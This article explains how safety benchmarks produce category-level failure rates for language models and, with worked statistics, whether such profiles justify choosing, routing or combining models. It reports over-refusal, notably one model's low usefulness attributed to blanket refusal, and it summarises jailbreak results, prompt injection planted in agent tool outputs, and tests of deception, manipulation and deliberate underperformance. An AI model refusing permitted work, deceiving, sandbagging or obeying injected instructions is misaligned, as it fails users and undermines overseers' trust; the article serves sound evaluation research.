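# Category-level safety scores of language models and whether they justify choosing a model for deployment

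## What a category profile is and what it is used to decide

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test requests, most of which a model should refuse, and a procedure for deciding whether each response is harmful. Many benchmarks sort the requests by subject and publish an overall score along with separate scores for fraud, self-harm, cybercrime and other kinds of harm. A bank and a mental-health charity expect different dangerous requests, so each may want to choose the model with the best score in the category closest to its work.

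A category is a group of test prompts about one kind of harm or situation, also called a scenario type, domain or dimension in some papers. A model's failure rate in a category is the share of that category's prompts on which the model behaves harmfully. Papers report it as a harmful-response rate or unsafe rate, or as an attack success rate when the prompts include an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. A model's category profile is the set of its failure rates across all the categories of a benchmark.

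### How a benchmark produces a profile

A category profile begins with a list of harms. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Using it as a guide, they wrote 510 harmful requests by hand, and they removed or altered candidates that many people would have innocent reasons to make. Of these requests, 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. Later studies mostly reuse the 400 text prompts, and *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) gives their division into seven categories. The last column below, calculated from the category sizes, shows how much one response changes a category's failure rate.

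| HarmBench category | Text prompts | What it covers | Effect of one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 56 | weapons, illegal drugs | 1.8 points |
| Copyright | 100 | text of books, song lyrics | 1.0 point |
| Cybercrime | 67 | hacking, malware, CAPTCHAs | 1.5 points |
| Harassment | 25 | bullying, hate speech, encouraging self-harm | 4.0 points |
| General harm | 22 | graphic content, unsafe practices, privacy violations | 4.5 points |
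| Illegal activity | 65 | fraud, trafficking, theft, violent crime, assisting suicide | 1.5 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | propaganda, election interference, defamation | 1.5 points |

HarmBench has no column specific to the charity or the bank in the example. It counts encouragement of self-harm as harassment, and it puts help with suicide under illegal activity, along with fraud, theft and extortion. Other teams divide harms differently. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted 204 provisions from public safety guidelines in the European Union, the United States, China and other places, and derived 11 broad categories, 34 narrower ones and 84 labels at the finest level. Suicide and self-harm is one of the 11 broad categories. AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons that *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation,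 and Benchmarking* (2026) reanalysed, has 12 hazard categories. Because each benchmark's makers choose its categories, columns with similar names in two benchmarks may contain rather different requests.

Next, each model answers the prompts. Zhang collected one response to each of 400 prompts from six models, 2,400 responses in all. The temperature was set to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, at which the same model may refuse a request one time and comply the next. A tester can also send the prompts unchanged or wrap each in an attack. Mazeika and colleagues did both, and when an attack produced several versions of a request, they calculated the share of versions that succeeded.

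A judge, which is a language model together with its instructions, then labels every response harmful or safe. For most of HarmBench, the judge is a version of Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the purpose. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a validation set, so every published rate contains some errors. The judge is instructed to count a response as harmful if the tested model plainly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote contains mistakes. For copyright prompts, a program instead compares the response with the protected text and counts a failure only if the model reproduced that text. This stricter standard lowers the copyright rates, so a model with a lower rate for copyright than for cybercrime is not necessarily better behaved about copyright. Two models' copyright rates can still be compared with each other, because both models face the same standard.

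A model's failure rate in a category is the number of its responses in that category that the judge labelled harmful, divided by the number of prompts in the category. An overall score can be calculated in two ways, which may give different results. Suppose a model fails on 40 of the 100 copyright prompts and on nothing else. Its failure rate over all 400 prompts is 10%, but the average of its seven category rates, with each category weighted equally, is 5.7%.

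A model can achieve low failure rates by refusing nearly everything. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a profile of failure rates does not measure it. Li and colleagues scored usefulness from 0 to 3 alongside safety. They found that GPT-OSS-120B had consistently low unsafe rates in their 11 categories but usefulness scores mostly below 1.5, and they attribute this pattern partly to blanket refusal. Some benchmarks test for over-refusal directly with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

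Two further sources of test data are *HELM Safety* and *AgentDojo*. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is a public leaderboard that scores models on five safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. Its version 1.17.0 covers 81 models on HarmBench's 400 text prompts, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, and sends each request directly, without an attack. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are models that operate tools such as an e-mail account. It plants hostile instructions in what the tools return and uses program code to check whether the agent carries them out. AgentDojo groups its tests by four working environments (office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking), so its categories are kinds of situation rather than kinds of harm. The first release had 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal;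 *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the current number as over 900.

### When the categories matter to a choice

The table below is an invention, made simple enough to work through by hand.

| Invented failure rates | Fraud | Self-harm | Cybercrime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 12% | 6% | 7.3% |
| Model B | 9% | 5% | 8% | 7.3% |

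The two models tie on the overall score, but A is safer for fraud and cybercrime, and B is safer for self-harm.

Each score in such a table reflects how safe the model is overall, how difficult the category is for all models, and an interaction, which is whatever the first two leave unexplained. The two models' average failure rate on self-harm is 8.5%, and since A and B are equally safe overall, each would be expected to fail at that rate. A fails on 12%, which is 3.5 points more than expected, and B fails on 5%, which is 3.5 points less. The interaction is 2.5 points in A's favour for fraud and 1 point in A's favour for cybercrime.

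A category profile adds something useful to the overall score only if the order of the models changes between categories, as it does for A and B. An interaction without such a change is not enough. Suppose a model C fails half as often as A in every category, on 2%, 6% and 3% of the prompts. The gap between A and C varies from 2 to 6 percentage points, which is an interaction on that scale. But C is safer in every category, and so for any mixture of fraud, self-harm and cybercrime requests, and the overall score is enough to choose between them. In a larger group, the change in order must also affect which model ranks first, because a swap between the fourth and fifth models would not alter anyone's decision.

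Another advantage of using a change of order as the criterion is that the model with the lower failure rate in a category also has the lower odds of failing (the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing). The size of an interaction, however, depends on the scale. C's odds of failing are roughly half of A's in all three categories, so the interaction nearly disappears when measured in terms of odds. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026), a study of safety routing, measures interaction on the logarithm of the odds for its comparisons.

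Reports about profiles do not always distinguish between models changing rank from one category to another and models having different worst categories. In tests of models that are now old, Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often on misinformation for Llama 2 and the GPT models, and on chemical and biological weapons and drugs for Baichuan 2 and Starling. This interaction between model and category may interest a developer who wants to repair a model, but it does not imply that the models change rank. For example, a model that fails on 10% of one category and 20% of another has a different worst category from a model that fails on 40% and 30%, but it is safer in both.

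Published scores do show models changing order between categories. Li and colleagues picked out three recent open-weight models with overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, nearly tied like A and B. Of the three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate for suicide and self-harm, 20.1% against 13.0% for Kimi-K2.6, but the lowest for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, at 13.7%. MiniMax-M3 had the highest rate for intellectual property. The gaps were larger in narrower categories. The three models were within 0.3 points of one another for crime and violence as a whole, but 8.3 points apart in its animal-welfare subcategory, and their rates on radiological and nuclear requests ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Narrower categories also contain fewer prompts, with the full set of 3,489 averaging about 42 for each of its 84 labels.

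*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark with seven public categories, also found that the models' ranking changed between categories when the requests came with attacks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared whole benchmarks instead of categories and attributed 1.9% of the variation in about 60,000 safety outcomes to the interaction between model and benchmark. That share is small, but the models' safety ranking still depended on the benchmark.

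### Three uses of a profile

The most obvious use is to pick one model. The available models form a pool, and the best fixed model is the one with the lowest failure rate. Buyers making this choice can use Microsoft's model leaderboard, which compares models on safety, quality and cost. Whether A or B is better depends on the requests the buyer expects. Suppose that 70% of a bank's dangerous requests concern fraud, 10% self-harm and 20% cybercrime. A would then fail on 5.2% of them and B on 8.4%. If 80% of a charity's dangerous requests concerned self-harm, 10% fraud and 10% cybercrime, A would fail on 10.6% and B on 5.7%.

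Such sums assume that future requests will resemble the test prompts. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore distinguish two ways of finding the best fixed model. A deployer can choose it beforehand, using data other than the test data, or an evaluator can identify it in hindsight, using the test data itself. The selection cost is the failure rate of the model chosen beforehand minus that of the model chosen in hindsight. If a deployer has figures only for fraud and cybercrime, A looks better, with an average failure rate of 5% against B's 8.5%. Self-harm is then a held-out category, used only to test the choice. A fails on 12% of self-harm prompts and B on 5%, so the selection cost is 7 percentage points.

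A deployer can also keep both models and use a router, a component that chooses which model answers each request. A router that sent every self-harm request to B and everything else to A would lower the average failure rate in the invented table from 7.3% to 5.0%, provided it classified every request correctly. Studies often compare routers with an oracle, a hypothetical router that picks a model that succeeds whenever the pool has one, and so fails only on prompts where every model fails. The profile doesn't show how many such prompts there are for A and B. On fraud, the oracle fails on 4% of prompts if B fails everywhere A does, and on none if the two models fail on entirely different prompts. Its average failure rate across the three categories could be anywhere from 0% to 5.0%. A related method is fallback, in which a classifier stops the first model and the system hands the request to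 a second.

The remaining use is to combine models in an ensemble, which runs several models on the same request and merges their answers or verdicts by a rule. A cautious rule would refuse whenever either A or B refuses. If every safe response is a refusal, the ensemble gives a harmful answer only when both models would have given one. The same range of 0% to 5.0% therefore applies, and the profile again cannot narrow it. Narrowing it requires knowing whether the models fail on the same prompts, which category averages don't show. The rule can also increase over-refusal, because a harmless request is refused if either model refuses it.

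To justify picking, routing or combining models, the 7-point difference between A and B on self-harm would have to reappear with other self-harm prompts and under another competent judge, and hold for the requests that users actually send. Routing also needs a router that can identify self-harm requests, and an ensemble needs models that fail on different requests. Even getting the same difference with other prompts is hard in a small category. HarmBench's harassment category, for example, has 25 prompts, so 7 points amount to fewer than two responses.

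## What published profiles show

Several large comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 conclude that no model is safest in every category. Their results mix three findings: some categories are harder for every model, some models are safer than others in every category, and some models swap ranks from one category to another, as A and B did. Only the third gives a buyer a reason to look beyond the overall score.

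Four comparisons supply most of the evidence. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial models in ten domains. Contreras works for Aymara, a firm that sells safety evaluations, and Aymara's own model wrote the prompts and judged the responses. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models through nine benchmarks for what it calls frontier risks, such as deception, manipulation and deliberately doing badly in tests. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful texts written by 23 models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports attacks on four of the most capable models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

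| Study | Models | Categories | Tests behind the scores | Judge | Intervals for single categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 20, tested May–June 2025 | 10 | 20 to 25 prompts per category | Aymara's model | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14, released 2024–2025 | 9 | not listed with the scores | varies by benchmark | none |
| Ma and colleagues | 23, released July 2025–May 2026 | 15 | 10 texts per category for half of the score | automated scorer and GPT-4o-mini | none |
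| Timm and colleagues | 4, tested July 2026 | 5 | 1,500 attacks per model | evaluator checked against human labels | only for each model's total |

### Some categories are harder for every model

Contreras's clearest result is the gap between domains. On average, the 20 models responded safely to 95.7% of the misinformation prompts but only 24.3% of those on privacy and impersonation. Part of this gap comes from the privacy rules that Aymara wrote, which forbid impersonating anyone without their verifiable consent. Contreras suggests that developers may regard imitations of public figures as creative or satirical.

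Two of the paper's examples of uneven models reflect how difficult or easy the domains are. No model scored above 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, yet Contreras presents that score as a vulnerability of Claude Haiku 3.5, which had the highest average, 86.2%. Command R's 90.9% on misinformation was below the average for that domain, where 12 of the 20 models had perfect scores. Contreras cites it to show that a weak model can excel in places, since Command R had the lowest average, 52.4%.

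Average safety rates differ even more across the nine tests in DeepSight. The safety rate, which is 100% minus the failure rate, averages from 96.7% on a test labelled AIRD down to 18.8% on manipulation, where five of the 14 models scored below 5%. The tests come from different benchmarks, so each average partly reflects how strict the test's scoring is, as with HarmBench's copyright prompts.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a multilingual study of seven models under attack, found the same top and bottom categories for every model. Among HarmBench's categories, attacks on all seven models succeeded least often for harassment and bullying. When the study sorted the same requests by a different scheme, the top category was again the same for every model. Mazeika and colleagues had found different worst categories in their older models. The 2026 study warns that many of its narrower categories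 contain only one to five requests, so their rates mean little.

In a rough calculation from the published figures, differences in difficulty between domains account for 64% of the variation among Contreras's 200 scores, measured by squared differences from the overall average. Differences in overall safety between models account for 15%, and the remaining 21% is interaction between model and domain, mixed with chance. For the 126 scores in DeepSight, the shares are about 85%, 2% and 13%.

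A buyer can ignore the large share of variation that comes from category difficulty, because choosing another model does not make a category easier. Overall safety explains about 42% of the remaining variation in Contreras's results and 15% in DeepSight's. The overall score is therefore a much weaker guide to DeepSight's individual tests, although this calculation can't show how much of the unexplained variation would reappear with new prompts.

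### Some models are safer in every category

The strongest case for choosing a model by its safety results comes from FAR.AI. Timm and colleagues tested each model with 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known techniques and 500 assembled with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. The costs below are estimates of what an attacker would spend to find one by random search. The figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

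| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap. Timm and colleagues report 95% intervals for the totals, using Wilson's standard formula. It gives roughly 1.1% to 2.8% for 18 successes in 1,000, and 0% to 0.4% for none in 1,000. With expert guidance, the difference is between 231 successes in 500 and none. The preceding models from the two stronger developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks, so the result is less likely to reflect a single lucky release.

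Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in any of the five domains, so Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can at best tie them on this measure. Grok 4.5 did so on biological threats, where the expert-guided attacks produced no universal jailbreak. A buyer worried about any mixture of these threats would therefore prefer one of the two stronger models, without needing the category results. These results are the strongest evidence for choosing a model by safety, and they support using the overall score to do it.

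The domain results could still help a developer find weak points. For the two weaker models, random and expert-guided attacks ranked the ten combinations of model and domain almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the pattern did not depend much on how the attacks were assembled. The pattern can change with a new release, though. Expert-guided attacks yielded ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had similar or larger numbers in the other four domains.

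A model can have a count of zero and still comply with some requests, because an attack that succeeded on 70% of a domain's requests would not be counted. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses. In its announcement, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The counts do not rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, and the tests do not cover fraud, the bank's main concern, or self-harm, the charity's main concern.

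Large overall gaps also appear in milder subjects. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety test of seven models, reports failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. These rates are averages over three runs, and the gap is large compared with the variation between runs. The study reports that variation for the overall rates but not for individual risk categories.

A very low overall failure rate limits how badly a model can do in any sizeable category. If all of Claude Fable 5's failures fell in a category with a tenth of the prompts, it would fail on 23% of that category. That rate would be serious, but still far below GPT-5.4's average failure rate over the whole benchmark. GPT-5.4 might do better in some categories, so the overall rates alone don't prove that Claude Fable 5 is safer in all of them.

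*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) adds that the gap between models can widen under attack. Most of the models it tested had low failure rates on plain requests, although DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed on 11.67%. Under attack, the Claude models' rates stayed negligible, while some other models' rates rose sharply. These results are evidence that the models differ in overall safety, but not that they differ in every category.

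Contreras's comparison establishes much less about individual models. A statistical test found some difference among the 20 averages (p = 0.04), but no pair of models differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. The test treated a model's ten domain scores as ten measurements of the same thing, so large differences in difficulty between domains counted as noise. The published test does not establish that the 34-point gap between the first and last models is real, though it may well be. All 20 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old by now.

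### Some models change places between categories

DeepSight gives the clearest published example of models changing rank from one test to another. The models' overall safety rates span about 13 points, from 62.09% to 74.93%, but the differences on single tests are often larger. The table below shows results on four of the nine tests for the three models with the highest overall rates and for Claude Sonnet 4.5. WMDP tests for knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, and MASK and DeceptionBench test honesty.

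| Safety rate in DeepSight | Overall | Manipulation | MASK | DeceptionBench | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 74.9% | 1.1% | 63.9% | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 33.3% | 42.7% | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.1% | 23.3% | 52.4% | 95.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.9% | 4.4% | 75.2% | 78.3% | 55.8% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-4o are only 1.3 points apart in overall safety, but GPT-4o is 32 points safer on manipulation, while Kimi is 21 points safer on DeceptionBench and 26 points safer on WMDP. A buyer concerned mainly with manipulation would choose a different model from one concerned mainly with weapons.

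Zhang and colleagues write that no model ranks first on more than two of the nine dimensions, which is true only if ties do not count. GPT-4o is first outright on two and tied for first on two more. On one of the tied tests, which covers reasoning under pressure, all scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test has 32 items. Five models tied for first with 31 out of 32. Counts of first places exaggerate small differences, because one more mistake would have removed any of the five from the top.

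Only two of the 91 pairs of models in DeepSight's table have one model that is at least as safe as the other on every test: GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, and Llama-3.3-70B and InternLM3-8B. In every other pair, each model is safer than the other on at least one test. Some of these differences are trivial. For example, Mistral-Small-24B beats GPT-4o on only one test, by 0.09 points. Others are hard to attribute to chance. On manipulation, Kimi's score corresponds to about 1 safe result in 90, while GPT-4o's corresponds to about 30 in 90.

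The models' ranking also changed between DeepSight's two groups of tests. Besides the nine frontier risks, Zhang and colleagues tested the same 14 models on requests for harmful content and on factual reliability, and divided them into four tiers. Kimi, which ranked first overall on frontier risks, was in the lowest tier, while Qwen3, which ranked twelfth, was in the highest. A model's overall score in either group would have given a buyer a poor idea of its results in the other.

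The order of models can also change with how obvious a danger is. In *OOD-MMSafe*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that read text and images on 455 scenarios whose danger was hidden in the combination of an innocent question and a picture. They then repeated the scenarios with the malicious intent made explicit in the question. Two judges, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-VL-32B, scored each response, and their scores were averaged.

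Gemini 3 Pro failed to recognise hidden danger in 29.7% of scenarios, against 52.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. When the intent was explicit, Gemini did worse, with a failure rate of 3.5% against 0.2% for o4-mini. Both comparisons use several hundred scenarios, so they are better supported than most differences between narrow categories. The failure rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, since Wen and colleagues selected scenarios in which leading models had failed.

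In Contreras's data, the order of models in one domain also differs from their overall order, but on a much smaller scale. The published minimum and maximum scores imply that Grok 3, thirteenth overall, responded safely to at least 40.9% of the privacy and impersonation prompts, while Amazon's Nova Lite, seventh overall, responded safely to 22.7%. Because that domain has only 22 prompts, the difference of at least 18 points amounts to four or five responses.

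A low failure rate on one kind of test may be a poor guide to results on another. GPT-5.4 did worst of the seven models on child safety in *CAREBench*, but its failure rate under single-message attacks in Cisco's *proprietary problems* was only 2.7%. *Proprietary problems* also found gaps of more than 15 points between single-message and longer attacks for eight of 15 models.

### HarmProfile measures severity

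Ma and colleagues collected more than 80,000 harmful texts that models had written after their safeguards failed, and scored how harmful each model's texts were. A high score therefore means that a model's harmful output is severe and specific, not that the model produces it often. The contrasts they report look like the changes of order in DeepSight, but the two sets of scores measure different things.

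The study divides harms into 15 categories and 57 subcategories, but its main comparison uses only one subcategory from each category. For fraud, for example, it covers financial scams but not phishing or forged documents. The study also tested nine of its 23 models on all 57 subcategories. None of the 23 is a Claude model, and the only OpenAI models are GPT-5.4 Nano and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

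Ma and colleagues conclude that models have distinct risk profiles. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanization. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 on helping with jailbreaks and 0.35 on copyright. These are differences between categories within each model, and on their own they do not show that the ranking of any two models changes from one category to another.

The method of scoring makes the contrasts harder still to interpret. A model's harmfulness score in a category is

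H = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × W.

S is the average score from StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. W is a win rate, for which GPT-4o-mini compares ten of the model's texts with texts from three other models and picks the more harmful text each time. Since neither S nor W can exceed 1, GLM-5.1's score of 0.91 on financial scams requires a win rate of at least 0.82, which places it among the more harmful models in that category. Its score of 0.47 on dehumanization is compatible with any win rate from 0 to 0.94, so it might have ranked just as high there.

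A win rate also depends on the opponents, so adding or removing models could change a model's score even if its own texts stayed the same. Each win for one model is a loss for another, so the average win rate should be near 0.5 in every category, however severe the texts are. Half of the score therefore barely reflects differences between categories.

The two halves of the score correlate only moderately (0.41). Ma and colleagues argue that combining them ensures a model counts as robustly harmful only if both scorers rank it highly. This works for scores near the top, such as 0.91. But a score near 0.5 can come from two middling results or from one high and one low, and the correlation suggests that such disagreements are common. Ma and colleagues also warn that other scorers could change the rankings.

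A deployer still needs to consider severity, but together with the failure rate. Suppose one model fails on 2% of fraud requests with an average severity of 0.9, and another fails on 10% with an average severity of 0.5. Multiplying failure rate by severity gives 0.018 for the first model and 0.050 for the second. HarmProfile would rate the first model as more harmful, but a bank that expects many fraudulent requests would probably prefer that model.

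## How much of a category difference is sampling noise

A failure rate depends partly on which prompts the benchmark's makers happened to write. A different set of 25 equally suitable fraud requests would give each model a somewhat different score, and the gap between two models could shrink, grow or reverse. This sampling noise is largest in small categories. Readers can estimate its likely size from the failure rate and the number of prompts, even when a profile is published without confidence intervals.

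### The noise in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. A model's true failure rate is its rate over that whole population, and the benchmark supplies an estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

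The standard error of a failure rate p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that fails on 2 of HarmBench's 25 harassment prompts has a failure rate of 8%, with a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. A model that fails on 5 of them has a rate of 20%, with a standard error of 8 points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If many testers each drew new prompts and calculated an interval, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. For the model with 2 failures, the interval runs from −3% to 19%, although a negative failure rate is impossible.

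In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates and found that the usual 95% intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, only 92.5% of them contained the true value. When a model has no failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or Wilson's formula, which gives an interval of 2% to 25% for 2 failures in 25.

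Miller recommends the usual formula for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands. They add that a large benchmark split into sub-tasks should count as several small samples. A category profile splits a benchmark in this way, so a harassment score based on 25 prompts has only the precision of a 25-prompt sample, even if the full benchmark has 400.

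A perfect score in a small category doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 11.3% still has a 5% chance of completing 25 prompts without a failure (0.887^25 ≈ 0.05).

Setting the temperature to 0, as Zhang did with HarmBench, doesn't remove this noise. Miller divides the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the responses. Asking each question several times reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature can even increase the first part, because a model that would answer a question correctly 60% of the time may then always answer it correctly,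 which makes the differences between questions larger.

A category score can rest on very few questions. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 open models with at most 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions. The questions cover 14 risk categories, with five questions in each, so one response changes a model's category rate under a single attack by 20 percentage points.

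Wang and colleagues report success rates above 50% for illegal activity, economic harm and government decisions, but below 30% for health consultation. Each category has only five questions, so these figures are less precise than the large number of models and attacks makes them look. Suppose that the success rates of questions within a category, averaged over all models and attacks, have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error would then be 11 points for each category's average and 16 points for the gap between two categories, so a gap of 20 points could easily be due to chance.

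The study ran every experiment five times, but on the same questions. It also tried plain harmful questions from five other datasets and found consistent results, which supports its findings about the models' overall vulnerability. But even a real difference between these categories would mainly reflect how difficult they are, so it wouldn't help anyone choose a model.

### The noise in a gap between two models

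A gap between two models is noisier than either score. If the models answered separate sets of prompts, its standard error is

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If one model has 2 failures in 25 and another has 5 in 25, the gap is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.7 points. The approximate 95% interval runs from −7 to +31 points. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better but less convenient method, runs from −8 to +32. The model with more failures could actually be slightly safer than the other, or much less safe.

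An interval that includes zero is not evidence that the two models are equally safe. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. For these results, it gives an 88% probability that the model with 2 failures is safer. A buyer who must choose between them and knows nothing else about them should choose that model, but the result is a poor reason to pay much more for it or to accept more over-refusal.

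To find out how many prompts a reliable comparison needs, a tester has to decide how often the test should detect a real gap. This probability is the test's power, and 80% is a common choice. With separate prompts for each model and a 5% significance level, the number needed per model is about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a difference between true rates of 8% and 20% requires about 128 prompts per model, five times as many as HarmBench has for harassment. Detecting the self-harm gap between the invented models A and B, 12% against 5%, requires about 246 per model.

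The table applies these formulas to the sizes of several HarmBench categories, assuming failure rates of about 15%. The last column gives the true failure rate at which a model would have a 5% chance of showing no failures.

| Prompts | Standard error of one rate | 95% margin on a gap | Gap detected with 80% power | True rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (harassment) | 7.1 points | ±20 points | 28 points | 11% |
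| 56 (chemical and biological) | 4.8 points | ±13 points | 19 points | 5% |
| 65 (misinformation) | 4.4 points | ±12 points | 18 points | 5% |
| 100 (copyright) | 3.6 points | ±10 points | 14 points | 3% |
| 400 (whole benchmark) | 1.8 points | ±5 points | 7 points | 0.7% |

Detecting a small gap between two models takes far more prompts than most categories contain. In an example with invented but plausible figures, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The calculation already assumes that both models answer the same questions, which reduces the number needed.

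### When both models answer the same prompts

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompts, so two models can be compared prompt by prompt. A prompt on which both models fail, or neither does, gives no information about which is safer. McNemar's test therefore uses only the prompts on which exactly one model fails. If the models are equally safe, each of these prompts is as likely to count against one model as the other. The test's p-value is the probability, if the models are equally safe, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

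If one model fails 2 prompts and the other fails 5, the difference is not statistically significant even when the models are compared prompt by prompt. If the other model also fails both prompts that the safer model fails, the two models differ on only three prompts, all in the safer model's favor. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25. If the failures do not overlap at all, the split is 5 to 2 and the p-value rises to 0.45.

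This version of the test needs at least six prompts, all counting against the same model, to reach the 5% level. With five, the p-value is 0.06. In a category of 25 prompts, a gap smaller than 24 points therefore can't be significant, however the failures overlap. In a category of 100 prompts, six prompts amount to only 6 points.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of prompts a larger benchmark needs. If the safer model fails only prompts that the other model also fails, detecting the gap between 8% and 20% takes about 58 prompts instead of 128. Real savings will usually be smaller. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models, because some questions are harder for all of them. If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap. Miller calls this reduction "free", but it requires each model's result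 on each prompt, which a table of category percentages doesn't contain.

A disagreement about two older models shows how much the missing results can matter. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported that o1 gave fewer harmful responses than earlier models and refused fewer harmless requests. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed o1's comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts estimated from a published chart.

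| Test | Prompts | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 313 | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| XSTest (harmless requests) | 250 | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

On these public tests alone, Beyer and colleagues found good evidence that o1 was safer, but not that it refused fewer harmless requests. The evidence about harmful requests depended on the automated judge. With human labels, the models scored 92% and 90% on StrongREJECT, a difference with a p-value of 0.38. Beyer and colleagues still accept the original paper's overall conclusion because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

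Their calculation for XSTest treats the two models as if they had answered separate prompts. By their count, o1 wrongly refused 18 requests and Claude 28. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.002 if all 18 were among Claude's 28, and about 0.18 if no request appeared in both groups. The totals alone therefore don't show how strong the evidence for o1 is.

### Prompts that share a template

These formulas assume that each prompt is drawn independently from the population. But some benchmarks contain several versions of one template, such as the same request with different targets. A model that refuses one version will often refuse the others, so each extra version adds little information.

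The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if versions of a template produce results no more alike than unrelated prompts do, and 1 if a model always treats every version the same way. With m prompts from each template, the variance of the score is larger by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 25 prompts come from five templates with five versions each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 3, so the 25 prompts are about as informative as eight independent ones. If the design effect is the same for both models, the interval for the 12-point gap widens from (−7, +31) to (−21, +45).

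*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with a small model from 2024 on a math test. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored the model on them. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent were about equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

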